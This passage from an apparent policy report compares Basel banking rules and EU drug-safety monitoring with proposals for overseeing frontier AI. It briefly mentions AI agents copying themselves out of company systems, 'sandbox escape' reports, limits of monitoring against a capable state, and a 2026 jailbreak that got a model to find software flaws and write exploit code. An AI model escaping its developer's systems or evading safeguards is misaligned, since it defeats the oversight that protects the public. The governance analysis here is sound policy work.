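The standard had no legal force in a country until that country adopted it. In the United States, Congress had already used the Dodd-Frank Act to cap a large bank's exposure to any one company at 25% of the bank's "capital stock and surplus", and had let the Federal Reserve, the US central bank, choose a lower limit. The Federal Reserve's *Single-Counterparty Credit Limits for Bank Holding Companies and Foreign Banking Organizations* (2018) describes how the central bank developed a final rule from that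 ceiling.

Congress set the ceiling, and the Federal Reserve wrote the details. It made its first proposals in 2011 and 2012 and received 83 comments. In 2016 it issued a new proposal, partly because of those comments and its own impact studies, and partly to take account of the Basel standard, which it used as one of its models. It received about 30 more comments. Before the Federal Reserve finished, Congress changed the law to exempt many smaller banks. The final rule came out in August 2018, and the most important American banks had to comply from January 2020, a year after the Committee's target date.

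Other members then check whether a country has adopted a standard faithfully. A Swiss official led the review of the American rule, with experts from France, India, Germany and Britain. The American agencies assessed themselves from June to September 2022, and the team examined the rule until the following March. A separate group and the full Committee then checked the team's findings. The Basel Committee's *Assessment of Basel large exposures regulations* (2023) gave the United States the second-highest of four grades, "largely compliant".

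The main fault was that the American rule let banks use internal models to measure their exposures from derivatives. The industry groups had asked for this in 2013, and the Committee had refused. The American agencies replied that extra reports from banks let them supervise large exposures properly, but did not promise to change the rule.

Britain received the same grade in the Basel Committee's *Assessment of Basel large exposures regulations* (2025), after a review led by a Japanese official. During the review, the British regulator removed an exemption and stopped banks from using property as collateral to reduce their measured exposures. So peer review can coincide with changes in national rules, even though the Committee can't order them.

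The reviewers also marked Britain down for leaving out some methods of measuring exposures. Britain's regulator replied that the reviewers were still using the 2014 text, although the Committee had since replaced those methods. Any standard-setter that revises its rules often faces this difficulty, because members may still be adopting one version when the next is already available. The Committee has since started to review how members adopted the final Basel III revisions to risk-weighted assets and the leverage ratio (Basel Committee, December 2025).

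These reviews compare the text of a country's rules with the text of the Basel standard. The American and British reviewers didn't assess whether the countries' banks had become more resilient, so a good grade is evidence that a country adopted the standard faithfully, but not that the standard is a good one.

### Mehta's version for AI

Mehta would copy much of this arrangement for frontier models that companies use internally. These are often a company's most capable models, but most regulation applies only after release. Developers and outside researchers would report dangerous abilities and security failures to a government coordinator. The coordinator would pass each report to experts on cyberattacks, biological and chemical threats, loss of control, or theft and sabotage of models. As with Basel standards, each country would have its own authority but use a shared reporting format.

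Instead of capital, a developer would need "safety buffers", such as more testing, stricter isolation from other computer systems, or a slower expansion of the model's use. Mehta uses three measures to decide how large they should be. The first, effective compute-at-risk (ECAR), estimates how much damage a model could do if it behaved badly:

ECAR = C × A × R

C is the effective compute used to train the model. A is its autonomy on a scale from 0 to 1, where 1 matches the most autonomous system in the industry so far. R is its reach on a similar scale, where 1 matches the most widely deployed model. A model that can't affect anything outside a sealed test environment would score close to zero, so Mehta sets a minimum value of R for very capable models.

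The second measure, cumulative red-team hours, counts the time experts have spent trying to make the model fail. An hour counts for more if the tester is independent and has full access to the model. The third, the alignment robustness score, runs from 0 to 1 and measures how consistently the model behaves safely under attack and on long, unfamiliar tasks.

Mehta's worked example is an invented research agent, Model X, which about 400 of a company's researchers use. Its training took 3 × 10²⁶ calculations. It has an autonomy score of 0.70, because it can use many tools but can't deploy code by itself, and a reach of 0.15, because its work feeds into software that other systems use. Its ECAR is therefore

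3 × 10²⁶ × 0.70 × 0.15 = 3.15 × 10²⁵.

But the company has disclosed only some of the tools the model can use, so the assessor gives ranges of 0.55 to 0.85 for autonomy and 0.10 to 0.25 for reach. Mehta uses the top of each range, which gives

3 × 10²⁶ × 0.85 × 0.25 ≈ 6.4 × 10²⁵.

The strictest tier in the example starts at 5 × 10²⁵, so Model X is in it only because of the uncertainty. A company that wanted a lower score would have a reason to disclose more.

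Model X has also had 1,680 hours of testing, but the weights reduce this to 588:

| Tester | Hours | Independence | Access | Weighted hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Company's own team | 1,200 | 0.3 | 1.0 | 360 |
| Outside contractor | 400 | 0.7 | 0.7 | 196 |
| Government institute | 80 | 1.0 | 0.4 | 32 |

The strictest tier requires 1,000 weighted hours and a robustness score of 0.75, and Model X scores only 0.62. The company therefore has to isolate the model from most of the network and stop it from writing to shared software until an independent audit. The company also can't give the model more users or tools, and has to arrange another independent evaluation. Because of the weights, the company's own team would need about 1,373 more hours to make up the missing 412 weighted hours, while a fully independent team with full access would need 412.

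But the relative scales can lower a model's score even when the model is just as dangerous as before. Suppose another company's model becomes the most widely deployed, with twice the reach of the previous leader. Model X's reach score would halve, and even its cautious ECAR would fall to about 3.2 × 10²⁵, well below the strictest tier. Mehta wants scores to move with the industry, but officials would then have to keep lowering the tier boundaries to prevent requirements from loosening.

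Mehta does provide for revision. The coordinator would review the reporting format at least once a year and could change it in an emergency, for example if AI agents began copying themselves out of a company's systems. It would also update a model's ECAR whenever the model's reach changed. Controls could tighten immediately after a dangerous test result. A public index would track how quickly abilities were growing across the industry. Officials could depart from the index when setting buffers but would have to explain their decision publicly.

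None of the measures is calibrated yet. The tier boundaries, the 1,000 hours, the 0.75 and the access weights are illustrations. Mehta would start with a voluntary pilot at one company, using standard tables so that any trained assessor would give a model the same scores for autonomy and reach. The pilot would also need to discount hours that testers spend repeating each other's work. Exercises with simulated thefts and attacks would then show how quickly people responded and whether they contained the damage.

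That would test whether the system can be run, but not whether a robustness score of 0.75 is safe enough. Researchers could test the threshold only by scoring many models in advance and comparing the scores with what later went wrong. Bank supervisors can compare capital ratios with decades of loan losses and bank failures. AI has no comparable record, so researchers would have to rely on smaller incidents and near misses. Mehta accepts that precise-looking numbers could give false assurance in the meantime and treats them as estimates for the pilot to test.

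## How the European drug safety committee handles a warning sign

Companies usually test a new medicine on a few thousand people before they sell it. If a side effect affects one patient in 20,000, a trial of 3,000 people has about a 14% chance of including at least one case. Regulators therefore have to keep looking for harm after approval, which is called pharmacovigilance.

### Why the EU created PRAC

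The French company Servier sold benfluorex in France as Mediator from 1976 to 2009. Regulators had approved it mainly for overweight people with diabetes, but many doctors prescribed it simply for weight loss. The drug could damage heart valves, and estimates of how many people it killed in France range from about 500 to 2,000. Servier had stopped selling it in Spain and Italy several years before France acted.

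In 2008, while Mediator was still on sale in France, the European Commission proposed the drug monitoring reform that created PRAC. The EU adopted the reform in 2010, and people often link it to this scandal, though the proposal came first. The scandal did add to the pressure for better monitoring, and the EU tightened its rules again in 2012.

Before the reform, EMA got its safety advice from a working party of the Committee for Medicinal Products for Human Use (CHMP), which recommends whether to approve new medicines. PRAC took over the working party's duties and many new ones, according to RAPS, an association for people who work in regulation. The preamble to the 2010 regulation mentions only the need for expertise and resources as a reason for the separate committee. An obvious argument it leaves out is that people who recommended a medicine may be slow to admit that they missed something.

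The separation is also incomplete. By law, CHMP must "rely on" PRAC's scientific assessment when it deals with safety (EU Monitor, *Amendments to Regulation (EC) No 726/2004*), but many of PRAC's recommendations still need CHMP's endorsement. PRAC's first chair, June Raine, and her deputy had both served on the old working party.

The EU countries, Iceland and Norway each appoint one committee member. The Commission appoints six independent scientific experts, one representative of patients' organisations and one of health professionals, according to EMA's *PRAC members* page. National appointees therefore hold 29 of the 37 seats, not counting the chair. Members serve three-year terms and meet every month. Under *Article 61a* (2020) of the EU's medicines regulation, they must consider a medicine's benefits as well as its risks, so they may accept a serious side effect in a cancer drug that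 they would reject in a hay fever tablet.

### From a report to a recommendation

Doctors and patients who suspect that a medicine caused harm can tell the national regulator or the company, which then sends a report to EudraVigilance, a database that EMA runs. Nobody has to prove that the medicine caused the harm before reporting it.

EMA screens the database's reports on substances used in at least one medicine with EU-wide approval. National regulators screen reports on the rest, and usually one country monitors a substance on behalf of the others. Staff receive a statistical summary for each substance every one, three or six months. They also have a list of medical conditions that are always serious and often caused by medicines. According to EMA's *Signal management* page, reports of these conditions get special attention regardless of the statistics.

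If something looks unusual, the people who found it check whether the evidence justifies more work, a step called validation. Under EMA's *Guideline on good pharmacovigilance practices (GVP) Module IX* (2017), they should check whether the label already mentions the reaction, how many cases remain after removing duplicates, and whether the timing makes sense. A case is more convincing if the symptoms began after the patient took the medicine, stopped when the patient stopped taking it, and have no other likely explanation.

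The next step, called confirmation, is to decide whether PRAC should examine the signal. For a medicine with EU-wide approval, the decision belongs to the rapporteur, the PRAC member already responsible for that medicine. For other medicines, it belongs to the country that monitors the substance. The rapporteur or country can decline, for example because another review already covers the problem, but has to give EMA and PRAC the reasons. If a signal involves several rapporteurs or countries, only one has to confirm it, whereas the Basel Committee needs consensus.

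PRAC then decides how urgent the signal is. It considers how severe the reaction is, how many people take the medicine, and whether they have an alternative. It can also extend the review to similar medicines. If the signal needs a full assessment, PRAC appoints a member to lead it and usually asks the company that first developed the medicine for data. The lead member drafts a report, the company and other members comment, and the committee adopts a recommendation.

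| Step | Who acts | Time allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Report a suspected reaction | Companies and national regulators | 15 days if serious, 90 days if not |
| Validate the signal | Whoever found it | No fixed limit |
| Confirm the signal | PRAC rapporteur or monitoring country | 30 days |
| Set priorities | PRAC | At a monthly meeting |
| Supply more data | Company | Usually two months |
| Assess the data | Lead member, then PRAC | Usually 60 days |
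| Endorse regulatory action | CHMP, for medicines with EU-wide approval | Next meeting, about two weeks later |
| Publish the recommendation | EMA | Within a month of the PRAC meeting |
| Apply to change the label | Company | Date set by PRAC, for example two or three months after publication |

The law sets the deadlines for reporting and confirmation. The 30-day limit, for instance, comes from *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) No 520/2012* (2012). The times for supplying and assessing data are only typical, and PRAC can shorten or lengthen them depending on the danger, according to EMA's *Questions & answers on signal management* (2026).

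Emergencies follow a faster route. A company that learns of a major problem, such as an unexpected number of deaths in a study, must notify regulators within three working days. PRAC can also hold extra meetings, as it did in 2021 over blood clots after a Covid-19 vaccine.

PRAC may recommend only routine monitoring, or it may recommend a new warning on the label, a letter to doctors or a safety study. For the most serious problems it can recommend a referral, a broader EU review that can end with regulators restricting a medicine or taking it off the market. The restrictions on valproate, an epilepsy drug that can harm unborn children, came from referrals.

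### What the screening statistic measures

EudraVigilance receives far too many reports for anyone to read them all with equal care, so EMA uses a statistic called the reporting odds ratio to find combinations of medicine and event that deserve a closer look. Suppose the database contains 100,000 cases, of which 1,000 involve one medicine:

| | Cases with the event | Cases without it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
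| The medicine | a = 20 | b = 980 | 1,000 |
| All other medicines | c = 200 | d = 98,800 | 99,000 |

Candore, Monzon and colleagues, in *The impact of mandatory reporting of non-serious safety reports to EudraVigilance*, give the formula:

ROR = (a ÷ b) ÷ (c ÷ d) = (20 ÷ 980) ÷ (200 ÷ 98,800) ≈ 10.1

A ratio of about 1 would mean that the event is no more common in reports about this medicine than in reports about others. Here the odds are ten times as high. But 20 cases are not many, so analysts also calculate a 95% confidence interval:

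exp[ln(ROR) ± 1.96 × √(1/a + 1/b + 1/c + 1/d)]

The square root is about 0.237, which gives an interval from 6.3 to 16.0. Nearly all of the uncertainty comes from the 20 cases, because 1/20 is much larger than the other three fractions combined.

*Conducting and interpreting disproportionality analyses derived from spontaneous reporting systems* describes a common rule that raises an alert if the lower end of the interval is above 1 and there are at least three reports, or five in a stricter version. The example passes easily. If the medicine had only two cases of the event among 100, the ratio would still be 10.1 and the interval would run from about 2.5 to 41. The lower end would be above 1, but two cases would be too few for an alert.

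The ratio depends on what people report, so it can change even when the medicine's effects don't. If a newspaper story about the side effect led to another 40 reports of it, the ratio would rise to about 30. Reports of the same event for other medicines can also hide a real problem. If a vaccination campaign added 3,000 such reports to the "other medicines" row, the ratio for the original medicine would fall from 10.1 to 0.63. EMA has studied how much reports about Covid-19 vaccines hid other signals in this way.

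The illness that a medicine treats may also cause the event. Reports about a heart medicine will often mention heart attacks because the people who take it have weak hearts. The ratio also doesn't measure how likely the event is, since the 1,000 cases are reports and not a count of everyone who took the medicine. It would be 10.1 whether the 20 events occurred among 10,000 users (one in 500) or 10 million (one in 500,000).

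Most alerts don't correspond to a known side effect. Candore and colleagues, most of whom worked at EMA, checked the alerts for medicines with EU-wide approval against a list of 37,154 known reactions. With a minimum of three reports, the screening raised 46,309 alerts, and 4,577 of them (9.9%) matched a listed reaction. Some of the others may have been real reactions that nobody had recognised yet. Only 7,256 of the listed reactions had any report in EudraVigilance, and the screening found about 63% of those.

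Raising the minimum to five reports would have cut the alerts by a third, to 30,483, and lost 434 of the matches. EMA's *Guideline on good pharmacovigilance practices (GVP) Module IX Addendum I* (2017) describes the same trade-off in general terms. Staff lose time for real alarms to false ones if the threshold is too low, and find real reactions late or miss them if it is too high. The guideline recommends that each organisation test its threshold on its own database and retest it as the database changes.

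### The signals of 2025

EudraVigilance received 1,765,581 reports in 2025, according to EMA's *2025 Annual Report on EudraVigilance* (2026). Almost two-thirds concerned cases outside the European Economic Area. Companies submitted roughly 80% to 97% of their reports on time, depending on the type, and national regulators submitted 71% to 86% of theirs on time.

EMA's staff reviewed 1,201 potential signals in detail. About two-thirds came from screening the database and most of the rest from scientific articles. By the end of the year, staff had closed 894 without validating them, were monitoring 99 and were still working on 175. The other 33 went to PRAC, along with 27 from national regulators.

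| Outcome of PRAC's 60 signals by the end of 2025 | Number |
|---|---|
| Change to the label | 26 |
| Routine monitoring only | 12 |
| Assessment still under way | 21 |
| Referral | 1 |

The label changes ranged widely. One warned that afatinib, a cancer drug, can make eyelashes grow. For clozapine, an antipsychotic that can dangerously reduce white blood cells, PRAC recommended a letter to doctors as well as a label change. The referral concerned a live vaccine against chikungunya, a disease spread by mosquitoes, and came after some elderly people needed hospital treatment. These figures show that the committee often acts on what it assesses, but they don't measure how many patients avoided harm as a result.

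The EU has also dropped a part of the procedure that produced very little. From 2018, companies that made certain medicines had to search EudraVigilance themselves and notify regulators of any signal they validated. By the end of 2025, they had sent 61 separate notifications, of which regulators considered 13 valid and only one reached PRAC. The EU ended the separate notifications in August 2025, though companies must still monitor the database and keep their labels up to date. EMA planned to update its 2017 guideline to match in the second quarter of 2026, according to its *Questions and Answers on Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/1466* (2026), so the guideline still described the old duty for at least several months after it ended.

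In 2023 the Commission proposed new pharmaceutical laws that would reduce EMA's main committees for human medicines from five to two. PRAC and CHMP would remain, so safety monitoring would still have its own committee, while three specialist committees would lose their separate status. Cooke, EMA's executive director, writes in *Introduction* that the Commission, Parliament and Council have now reached a political agreement on the legislation. The industry newsletter RegIntelHub expects the new laws to apply from 2028.

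### What AI incident monitoring would need

*Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) argues that thresholds based on training compute miss much of what happens after training, when a model can become more capable if its user gives it tools or lets it make many attempts at a task. In the paper's example, an ability that would normally take 10²⁶ calculations to train might take only 10²⁴ if the model does more work each time somebody uses it. Regulators would then have to monitor how people use models, and the paper includes pharmacovigilance among the existing monitoring systems that offer lessons.

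A similar system for AI would first need incident reports. State laws already require developers to report some incidents, but a hospital or bank may notice a model's dangerous behaviour before its developer does. The drug system accepts reports from doctors and patients for the same reason. It also provides some evidence on which incidents to include. When Candore and colleagues added non-serious reports to the serious ones, the number of alerts that matched a known reaction rose only from 4,460 to 4,577. An AI regulator could reasonably start with serious incidents and near misses.

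For the worst dangers, waiting for three or five reports would be reckless. EMA's list of conditions that get attention regardless of the statistics is a better precedent. A similar list for AI might include a model copying itself to an outside computer or giving someone useful help with a biological weapon, and a single credible report of any event on it would be enough to start a review.

Regulators would also need to know how much people use each model. Suppose two AI agents have each been reported 20 times for breaking into a computer system without permission. If one has completed 10 million tasks and the other 50,000, their rates are 2 and 400 reports per million tasks. A developer that runs a model on its own servers can count the tasks, though closer monitoring of what users ask raises privacy problems. Nobody can reliably count the use of a model that people download and run themselves.

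The reporting odds ratio can be calculated without knowing how widely a medicine is used, but it would work less well for AI. The public version of EudraVigilance covers 4,525 active substances, so one dangerous medicine usually has little effect on the average for the rest. There are only a few leading AI models, and if they all had the same fault, each one's ratio would be close to 1 and the screening would miss it.

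Reports can be compared only if people use the same words for the same event. Drug regulators use a shared medical dictionary called MedDRA. Under EMA's addendum, two MedDRA terms count as synonyms if the person reporting a case couldn't be expected to know which one to choose. Without a similar rule for AI, eight reports of the same behaviour might be split evenly among "sandbox escape", "unauthorised access", "tool misuse" and "security breach", leaving each term with two reports, below the minimum of three. AI reports would also have to identify the exact version of the model and the tools it could use, because a developer can change either without changing the product's name.

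Much of the technology for monitoring deployed models already exists. Ansari rates 20 ways to monitor models, verify what they are running or enforce limits on their use, and finds that 15 rely on technology already in commercial use. The ratings are one researcher's judgement, although a second person checked seven of them and agreed on five. They also assume that whoever runs the model cooperates and that its users have limited skill. None of the 20 would be adequate against a highly capable state that ran the model itself.

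Someone must also have a duty to assess the reports. In the drug system, a particular person or country has 30 days to decide whether a validated signal should go to PRAC, and must explain a refusal. An AI law could copy that rule almost word for word. PRAC can also ask a company for everything it knows about a suspected reaction, and the company must by law cooperate, so an AI law would also have to give the assessor a right to the developer's records.

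## How long each kind of rule takes to change

Supporters of standing bodies usually expect them to respond faster than legislatures, and public records provide a rough test of this. Officials need time to draft a rule, and companies then get time to prepare for it. The preparation period is often longer than the drafting period.

The table counts calendar months. For Basel rules it uses the Basel Committee's own start dates, which many countries missed.

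| Rule | First evidence or draft | Text settled | Duty starts | Months to write | Months to start |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basel II | June 1999 | June 2004 | January 2008 | 60 | 43 |
| Basel III, first part | December 2009 | December 2010 | January 2013 | 12 | 25 |
| Basel limit on large exposures | March 2013 | April 2014 | January 2019 | 13 | 57 |
| Basel III, final part | December 2014 | December 2017 | January 2023 | 36 | 61 |
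| Basel cryptoasset standard | December 2019 | December 2022 | January 2026 | 36 | 37 |
| PRAC's warning on AstraZeneca's vaccine | March 2021 | April 2021 | April 2021 | 1 | Under 1 |
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | April 2021 | June 2024 | August 2025 | 38 | 14 |
| EU AI Act, stand-alone high-risk systems | April 2021 | June 2024 | December 2027 | 38 | 42 |
| California's SB 53 | January 2025 | September 2025 | January 2026 | 8 | 4 |

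The Basel Committee and PRAC are both permanent, but most Basel rules took about as long as the EU AI Act. California's legislature was faster than the Basel Committee every time.

### Basel II and Basel III

The Committee published its first consultation paper on Basel II in June 1999 and two more before it settled the text in 2004. Banks could use the simpler methods from the end of 2006 and the most advanced ones a year later. Many of the largest banks had therefore only just started using the new rules when the financial crisis came in 2008.

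The Committee agreed on Basel III more quickly. The investment bank Lehman Brothers failed in September 2008, and the Committee published its main proposals in December 2009 and settled the first text a year later. The crisis had weakened the banks' opposition, and G20 leaders had asked for new rules by the end of 2010. Even so, the first requirements took effect only in 2013, and some did not fully apply until 2019.

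The 2017 revisions were due to start in January 2022. On 27 March 2020, sixteen days after the World Health Organization called Covid-19 a pandemic, the Committee's oversight body postponed them by a year. So these officials can act within weeks when they only have to move a date and hardly anyone objects.

In March 2026, the overseers were still reviewing progress on the outstanding reforms, according to the Basel Committee's *Governors and Heads of Supervision welcome progress to implement Basel III* (2026). American regulators had a new proposal that spring, but Bautzer and Wilkes (2026) write in *One thing missing from US Basel III proposal* that it set no deadline, and that without one, banks' risk teams would struggle to get the resources to start work.

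Some Basel texts go unrevised for much longer. In September 2008 the Basel Committee published principles for managing liquidity risk, the danger that a bank runs short of cash. It later adopted new liquidity standards, but the principles had stood for almost eighteen years when the Basel Committee (2026) agreed in May 2026 to consider whether they needed targeted updates.

### The cryptoasset standard

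Cryptoassets are private digital assets, such as bitcoin, that depend on cryptography and shared electronic ledgers. They are a better comparison for AI than ordinary loans because the technology and its market kept changing while the Committee was writing.

The Committee warned banks about cryptoassets in March 2019 and published a discussion paper that December. It consulted on one draft in June 2021 and another in June 2022. Its oversight body endorsed the final text in December 2022, with a start date of 1 January 2025, as the law firm CMS noted in *BIS* (2022).

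The standard sorts cryptoassets into two groups. Group 1 includes digital versions of ordinary assets, such as a bond on a shared ledger, and some stablecoins, which are cryptoassets designed to hold a fixed value, usually one US dollar. Under the Basel Committee's *Cryptoasset exposures*, a stablecoin qualifies only if its reserves would cover every coin in circulation even under extreme stress, a supervisor applies capital and liquidity requirements to the issuer, and an outside auditor checks the reserves at least once a year. All other cryptoassets go into Group 2.

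The grouping greatly affects a bank's costs. The riskiest part of Group 2 has a risk weight of 1,250%, so $10 million of such assets counts as $125 million of risk-weighted assets. The 8% minimum then requires $10 million of capital, which means the bank's shareholders have to fund the entire holding. A $10 million digital bond with a risk weight of 100% would need only $800,000 of capital.

The Basel Committee had expected to revisit the text and had listed issues to monitor. After a review in 2023, it proposed changes to the reserves that a qualifying stablecoin may hold and to a statistical test of the coin's stability. In May 2024 the oversight body moved the start date to January 2026, saying the delay would help all members adopt the standard fully and consistently (Ledger Insights, *Basel crypto rules for banks delayed to 2026*). In July 2024 the Committee published the final amendments,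 which tightened the criteria for stablecoins (Basel Committee, 2024).

These amendments took seven months from draft to final text, compared with three years for the original standard. The Committee also found and fixed problems before the start date, which is what supporters of standing bodies hope for.

The market then changed again as stablecoins grew rapidly in 2025, and industry groups asked regulators to pause and revise the standard, according to Investment Executive's *Basel Committee to accelerate crypto review*. The Committee's chair, Erik Thedéen, told the *Financial Times* that the rules needed "a rework", as Unlock Blockchain reported. On 19 November 2025 the Basel Committee (2025) announced that it would speed up a review of parts of the standard, but the standard still took effect six weeks later.

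The expedited review has been slow. By December 2026, more than a year after agreeing to expedite it, the Committee had not decided to change anything. In February it noted the review's progress and promised an update later that year (Basel Committee, 2026). The oversight body endorsed the review in March, and the Committee repeated its promise in May. On 3 December it announced that the review was continuing and that an update would come in the first quarter of 2027, according to FinWave Japan's *バーゼル銀行監督委員会、銀行の暗号資産エクスポージャー健全性基準のレビュー継続、更新は2027年1〜3月期* (2026). The announcement didn't specify which parts were under review.

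The 2024 amendments mostly settled details, such as which reserves count. In 2025 the industry made a broader complaint, that the standard treats many stablecoins as harshly as far more volatile assets. It is harder for 45 institutions to agree on how to address that complaint, especially when their countries are writing different stablecoin laws.

Congress passed one of those laws, the GENIUS Act, in 2025. Senators introduced the first version in February, and the president signed the final one in July. But agencies have to write much of the detail, and the law may not take effect until January 2027.

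### Blood clots after a vaccine

PRAC's review of AstraZeneca's Covid-19 vaccine shows how fast a standing body can act. The EU authorised the vaccine on 29 January 2021, and millions of Europeans had received it by March.

| Date in 2021 | What happened |
|---|---|
| 7 March | Austria stops using one batch after a vaccinated person dies with multiple blood clots and another falls ill |
| 11 March | Denmark suspends the vaccine; PRAC has 30 reports of clots among almost 5 million vaccinated people and considers that no more than usual |
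| 15 March | Germany, France, Italy and Spain suspend the vaccine |
| 18 March | PRAC holds an extra meeting, finds a possible link to very rare clots combined with low blood platelets, and recommends a warning |
| 24 March | Doctors in the EU receive a letter about the risk |
| 7 April | PRAC concludes that the label should list these clots as a very rare side effect |

The total number of clots was misleading because clots are common, particularly in older people. PRAC found the problem by looking at rare types. By 16 March, about 20 million people in Britain and the European Economic Area had received the vaccine. At the usual rates, 1.35 cases of a clot in the veins that drain the brain would be expected among those under 50 within two weeks of vaccination. PRAC had 12 reports, about nine times as many.

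PRAC recommended a warning 11 days after Austria's decision and took 31 days to conclude that the vaccine had a new side effect. Several national governments moved faster. Denmark suspended the vaccine after four days, while PRAC was still advising countries to keep using it. It is debatable whether the suspensions did more good than harm, since they delayed protection against a disease that was killing thousands of Europeans every week.

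Ordinary signals take much longer. If every step takes its usual or maximum time, PRAC makes a recommendation about six months after someone validates the signal. The company may have another three or four months before it has to apply for the new label.

The harm may also go unnoticed for years before that. *Postmarket Safety Events Among Novel Therapeutics* (Downing, Shah and colleagues, 2017) followed 222 medicines that American regulators approved from 2001 to 2010. About a third later had a serious new safety problem that led to a withdrawal, a prominent warning or a public safety notice. The first such action came a median of 4.2 years after approval. That includes the time it took for enough patients to use the medicine and for doctors to notice the harm, so a faster committee could have removed only part of the delay.

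### The EU and California legislatures

The AI Act that the European Commission proposed on 21 April 2021 had no specific duties for general-purpose models. Parliament and the Council were still working on the text when OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, and they added such duties before reaching a deal in December 2023. The duties took effect in August 2025, 32 months after ChatGPT's release, but the Commission could not fine companies for breaking them until a year later.

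The duties for stand-alone high-risk systems were due to start in August 2026, but companies needed technical standards to show them how to comply. In 2023 the Commission had asked Europe's standards organisations to produce these by April 2025, but they missed the deadline. In November 2025 the Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus to delay the duties, and the next year the legislators approved a delay to December 2027. This took under a year, while the original Act had taken more than three. The standards organisations are permanent expert bodies, and in this case the legislature had to wait for them.

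California was much quicker. State senator Scott Wiener introduced SB 53 in January 2025 as a narrower bill mainly about whistleblowers and public computing. In July he added the duties to publish safety frameworks and report incidents. The governor signed the bill on 29 September, and it took effect on 1 January 2026, less than six months after Wiener added its main duties.

California had already spent much of 2024 debating SB 1047. SB 53 came into force 23 months after that bill was introduced in February 2024, which is still less than a third of the time the Basel Committee spent on cryptoassets. But SB 53 was easier to write than a bank capital standard because it lets each company design its own safety framework and only one state had to agree.

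### Restricting two models in June 2026

American officials acted within days when they restricted two developers' models in the summer of 2026, but they had no settled rule to apply. On 2 June President Trump signed an executive order that gave agencies until 1 August to set up a voluntary pre-release review of advanced models, according to the Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets*.

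Anthropic released two versions of a new model on 9 June. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was for general use. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and was available only to a small number of trusted partners for cyber defence. On 12 June, the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to cut off access for every foreign national, including its own foreign employees. The company had 90 minutes to comply, according to the law firm HSF Kramer (2026). It couldn't check its users' nationalities in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone.

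The department's legal basis was not public. Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, thinks it most likely used an "is informed" letter, which lets officials impose an export licence requirement on one company immediately, without public consultation. Officials had used such letters to stop sales of advanced chips to China, but never to control access to an AI model.

The government acted after learning that Amazon researchers had reported a jailbreak, a way around Fable's safeguards. They got the model to identify software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser, described the result as close to a working cyber weapon. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) argues in response that much weaker models could write the same code. Anthropic had an obvious interest in that conclusion, but there was no agreed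 measure of a jailbreak's severity to settle the argument. The company trained a new filter that blocks the technique in over 99% of cases, and the government lifted the controls on 30 June, after 18 days.

The second intervention was an informal request from two White House offices that OpenAI limit GPT-5.6 to partners the government had approved. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) reported the request on 25 June and described it as the first time the government had asked an American company to restrict a model before launch. The next day OpenAI gave about 20 approved companies access, according to Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026). Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI said it limited the release because the review process called for in the June order didn't exist yet.

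CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing office, ran more tests, and OpenAI released the model to the public on 9 July. A White House official denied that the government had cleared it, telling Axios that "No such permission is required or granted" (*Scoop*, 2026).

This speed caused problems. The order against Anthropic cut off cyber defenders in allied countries, and the EU lost access to Mythos days after the company offered it, according to Chatham House's *The US government's latest U-turn on Anthropic's Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026). Chatham House also notes that holding back a model just before release doesn't slow the development of the next one. Another developer couldn't have worked out from these two cases which test result would lead to a restriction or how to get one lifted.

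Anthropic has since started drafting a severity scale for jailbreaks with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. The scale would rate a jailbreak by how much ability it adds, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easy it is to use and how easily others could find it. If officials had agreed on such a scale in advance, they could have acted just as quickly in June and given reasons that others could check.

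### How far AI moves in the meantime

METR, a research organisation that tests AI models, measures their progress by "time horizon". This is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a skilled person, that a model completes half the time. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, report that time horizons on METR's mostly software tasks are doubling about every 3.6 months. At that rate, they grow after *t* months by a factor of

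2^(t/3.6).

Suppose a model can do 10-hour tasks on the day that evidence of a new danger appears:

| Time passed | Growth | New time horizon | Something that takes about this long |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 1.2 times | 12 hours | PRAC's vaccine review |
| 3 months | 1.8 times | 18 hours | The gap between test updates in Hassabis's plan |
| 7 months | 3.8 times | 38 hours | The Basel Committee's 2024 stablecoin amendments, from draft to final text |
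| 12 months | 10 times | 100 hours | SB 53, from introduction to force |
| 24 months | 100 times | 1,000 hours | The longest gap between threshold reviews under the FRONTIER Act |

This calculation only extends a past trend and is not a forecast. The same formula gives more than millionfold growth over the six years that the cryptoasset standard took, which mostly shows that it is unwise to extend the trend that far. A model that can do tasks ten times as long is also not necessarily ten times as dangerous.

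A general duty to test for dangerous cyber ability goes out of date much more slowly than the tests themselves, so it does not have to change as often. Quarterly updates might be enough for the tests if the body could finish each update in a meeting or two. If each update took seven months, as the Basel Committee's stablecoin amendments did, the body would often be updating tests for models that developers had already replaced.

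### Why some decisions were fast

The fast decisions were mostly about narrow questions. PRAC had to decide whether one vaccine caused one unusual kind of clot, and the first remedy was a few sentences on a label. The Basel Committee could postpone a start date in sixteen days, but for Basel II it had to decide how to measure the risk of almost every loan a large bank might make.

PRAC also had its data ready. Doctors already knew where to send reports, governments were counting doses, and researchers knew how common these clots had been before the pandemic. In the Fable case, officials had one report and no agreed way to judge it, so although they could act quickly, they had trouble showing they were right.

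Both PRAC and the Commerce Department already had the legal powers they used, and they needed few people to agree. The department could send the letter to Anthropic on its own, and PRAC can decide by majority vote if its members disagree. The Basel Committee needs consensus, and the EU needed Parliament and the Council to accept the same text. California also needed two legislative chambers and a governor to agree, but one party controlled all three, and an expert report had already done much of the preparatory work.

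These are only a few cases, and several are well known because they were unusually fast or slow. They can't show how much each advantage matters, particularly since PRAC had every advantage at once in 2021. They do suggest that permanence alone doesn't make a body fast. Permanence helps mainly by letting a body have a database, trained staff and powers in place before an emergency. A standing committee for AI that had to negotiate access to each new model, or reach consensus among all the developers, would probably be slower than California's legislature.

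The first revision would also have to wait until the body existed. In December 2008, the Commission proposed the law that created PRAC, and the committee first met in July 2012.

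## Whether standing bodies learn from their mistakes

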